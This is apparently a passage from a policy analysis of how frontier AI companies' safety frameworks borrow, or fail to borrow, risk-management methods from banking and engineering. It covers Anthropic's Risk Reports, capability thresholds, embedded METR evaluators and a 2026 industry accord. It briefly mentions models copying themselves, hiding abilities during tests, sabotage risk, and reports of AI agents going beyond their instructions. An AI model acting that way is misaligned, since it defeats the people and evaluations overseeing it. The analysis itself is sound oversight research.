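Risk assessment before training is the most surprising absence, because 94% of the survey's respondents supported it. Anthropic must report on its released models and on some that it uses internally, but not on models that it has only planned. Feakins and colleagues' objection to safety cases that start after training applies here too, and Collman and colleagues add that training can itself be dangerous. Campos and colleagues argue that a company can do most of the work, including choosing its risk tolerance and modelling the risks, before the final training run.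 Doing this work early would also delay the release less.

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a chief risk officer is its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approves decisions about models and receives staff reports of violations. The role combines jobs that banks try to keep apart. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, so the officer can't independently challenge that decision afterwards. Staff can also report a violation to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, which is a small check on the officer's power.

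The yearly outside review of Anthropic checks whether the company followed its main procedures but doesn't cover "substantive outcomes". Anthropic could publish every report on time, with every signature, and pass even if all the reports badly underestimated the risk.

In 2024 Anthropic also planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes, following the information security standard ISO 27001. This fits the survey's finding that information security standards were far more popular than enterprise risk management.

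Anthropic has gone furthest in justifying the risk that remains after safeguards. Since February 2026, its policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must describe the remaining risk for each threat and explain whether and why the benefits justify the overall risk. This is almost exactly what statement 22 of the survey proposed. However, Anthropic sets no limit on the remaining risk, and the company's own leaders approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee it asks for one, or if a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

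### Which of the ten techniques companies use

Every framework has some form of risk taxonomy, which sorts risks into categories. Most of these are very short. Nine of the 12 companies track two to four kinds of risk, and few explain why they left out the others. OpenAI went into more detail by dividing autonomy into parts, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests. NVIDIA keeps a list of potential hazards and links them to what they could damage.

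Meta writes threat scenarios, and xAI divides making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps at which AI could help. Both approaches partly resemble scenario analysis and causal mapping, but Koessler and Schuett wanted companies to imagine several different futures and look for loops between causes. Meta and xAI mostly describe how one attack would unfold, which is closer to the event trees that Koessler and Schuett rejected.

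Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, which is most of what a risk matrix needs. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, much as engineers using failure modes and effects analysis, another rejected technique, multiply a failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying scores can lead a company to deal with a nuisance before a catastrophe. For example, with invented scores from 1 to 5, a catastrophe with severity 5, likelihood 1 and detection difficulty 2 scores 10, while a nuisance with severity 2, likelihood 3 and the same detection difficulty scores 12.

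SaferAI's findings mention no company using the fishbone method, the Delphi technique, bow ties, cross-impact analysis, STPA or checklists, and Anthropic's current policy doesn't require any of them. Companies may still use them internally. For example, several ask outside experts for advice, and some of those consultations could follow the Delphi technique. Outsiders can't tell, and a company with a good bow tie diagram would have reasons not to publish it.

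### The companies' case for their approach

Companies have a good argument for basing their policies on capabilities, because capabilities are easier to estimate than risk, as Koessler and colleagues pointed out. Capability thresholds also let companies put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them.

The approach works best while models are clearly below the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't reach the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy didn't yet require one. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

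Under the new version, Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make "a strong argument" for safety, and says it can't yet specify which tests or safeguards will be needed. That brings the policy closer to a safety case. But Anthropic no longer promises to meet these recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

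Whether that is true depends on how the others would react. Suppose a careful company adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and two careless ones add 3 points each, for a total of 7. If the careful company stops and the others don't change, the total falls to 6. Stopping makes things worse only if it pushes the careless companies' combined risk above 7 points, perhaps because they gain customers or no longer have a safer rival to live up to. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this effect, but it requires the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report if comparisons with competitors play a major role in the decision to go ahead.

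The person who led the rewrite defends it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cautiously agrees that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. This defence is reasonable, but it also implies that Campos was right in 2023 that the original commitments were weaker than they looked.

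### Borrowed words

Khlaaf recommended safety cases for AI in March 2023. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accused AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning they use the terms of safety engineering while discarding the standards behind them. The paper is mainly about military AI, where an official who reads "safety case" may assume that a system meets the usual defence standards.

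One of their examples is Google DeepMind's plan to set a target for its safeguards based on a safety case. To an engineer this is backwards, because the target should come from the level of risk society accepts, and the safety case should show that the system meets it. An airline that based its limit for ruptured fuel tanks on its own safety case could choose whatever limit its tanks already met.

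"Red-teaming" has also changed its meaning. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI the term usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Even if the model refuses every request, the test doesn't show whether the company's staff would notice a real attack.

Khlaaf and Myers West compare the companies' vague claims with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to state how often a safeguard may fail when somebody needs it. At level 2 it may fail at most once in 100 times, and at level 4 at most once in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a filter meets these limits, a company would have to try about

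$$\frac{3}{0.01} = 300 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{3}{0.0001} = 30{,}000$$

random dangerous requests without a single miss. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, so passing would prove less for a filter than for a valve. But the 300 requests would be cheap to test, and SaferAI found no framework with a numerical limit of this kind.

The criticism still applies to the 2026 policy. Anthropic recommends that developers show that a model's help won't make people "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no figure for "significantly", so an increase in probability from 1% to 1.5% might or might not count.

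Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss worries about what AI systems might do on their own as speculative. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report on Anthropic's outside evaluators, wrote that reports of AI agents going beyond their instructions had appeared every week or two since late August 2026. An assessment that covered only the agents' intended use could easily have missed this behavior.

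Their strongest objection is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy engineers should only measure the risk and leave that decision to society. Anthropic partly agrees, and its policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The company judges its own arguments until someone sets up such an arrangement.

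### Assessors and auditors in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, and he committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other companies. The evaluators would check whether each company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). This would partly fill a gap in the 2025 frameworks, which mostly lacked assessment of training.

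The next month Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, the nonprofit that had helped to popularise scaling policies, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can demand the removal of a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

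Anthropic compares this to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't dismiss its inspectors. Gyges answers the question in the essay's title with "No," arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that some METR staff are too close to the company. METR had disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports partly answer this last objection by excluding anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with an employee. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release.

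OpenAI followed in November with agreements for embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI wrote that the assessors would publish independently, but that OpenAI could remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The broadest commitment was an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed with President Trump on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". In December the government and the companies set a deadline of 31 December for each company to form an internal team to monitor the safety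 of its models and hire an outside auditor. There is no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

If the companies comply, the accord will fill some of the largest gaps that SaferAI found. But they are to hire their auditors in December, before the January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). This order is odd because auditors need a standard to audit against. Participants in GovAI's 2023 workshop had already named the lack of agreed criteria for judging audits as an obstacle.

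### Where the practices came from

Many of these practices would probably exist without the two GovAI papers. The survey based some of its statements on existing company practices, so the fact that those practices continued isn't evidence of influence. Most companies published their frameworks after promising to do so at a government summit in Seoul in 2024, and California and the European Union have since written such frameworks into their rules. Anthropic credits banking for the idea of embedded inspectors. The accord followed weeks of embarrassing incidents.

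Anthropic wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that safety case methods had inspired how it judges safeguards, and that it had drawn on risk management in "other high-consequence industries". But it could have learned about both from many sources besides the 2023 reviews.

The review's selection of techniques is a better test of influence because it was more distinctive than the survey's advice. If companies had followed the review closely, at least one would probably have published a bow tie diagram or described a Delphi study in its framework, but SaferAI reports neither.

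The clearest evidence of the 2023 papers' influence involves SaferAI. Campos commented on a draft of the review, and the framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025 cites it and recommends two of its techniques, fishbone diagrams for tracing the causes of newly found risks and Delphi surveys for choosing thresholds. SaferAI based its 65 criteria on that framework and notes that many of them match practices the survey's experts had supported. It also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, with its framework, the only one of the 12 with a dedicated risk committee of senior managers. The 2023 papers therefore had a traceable effect on how outsiders grade AI companies, and perhaps on G42. For the companies with the most powerful models, no public evidence separates the papers' influence from that of governments, competitors and the older industries themselves.
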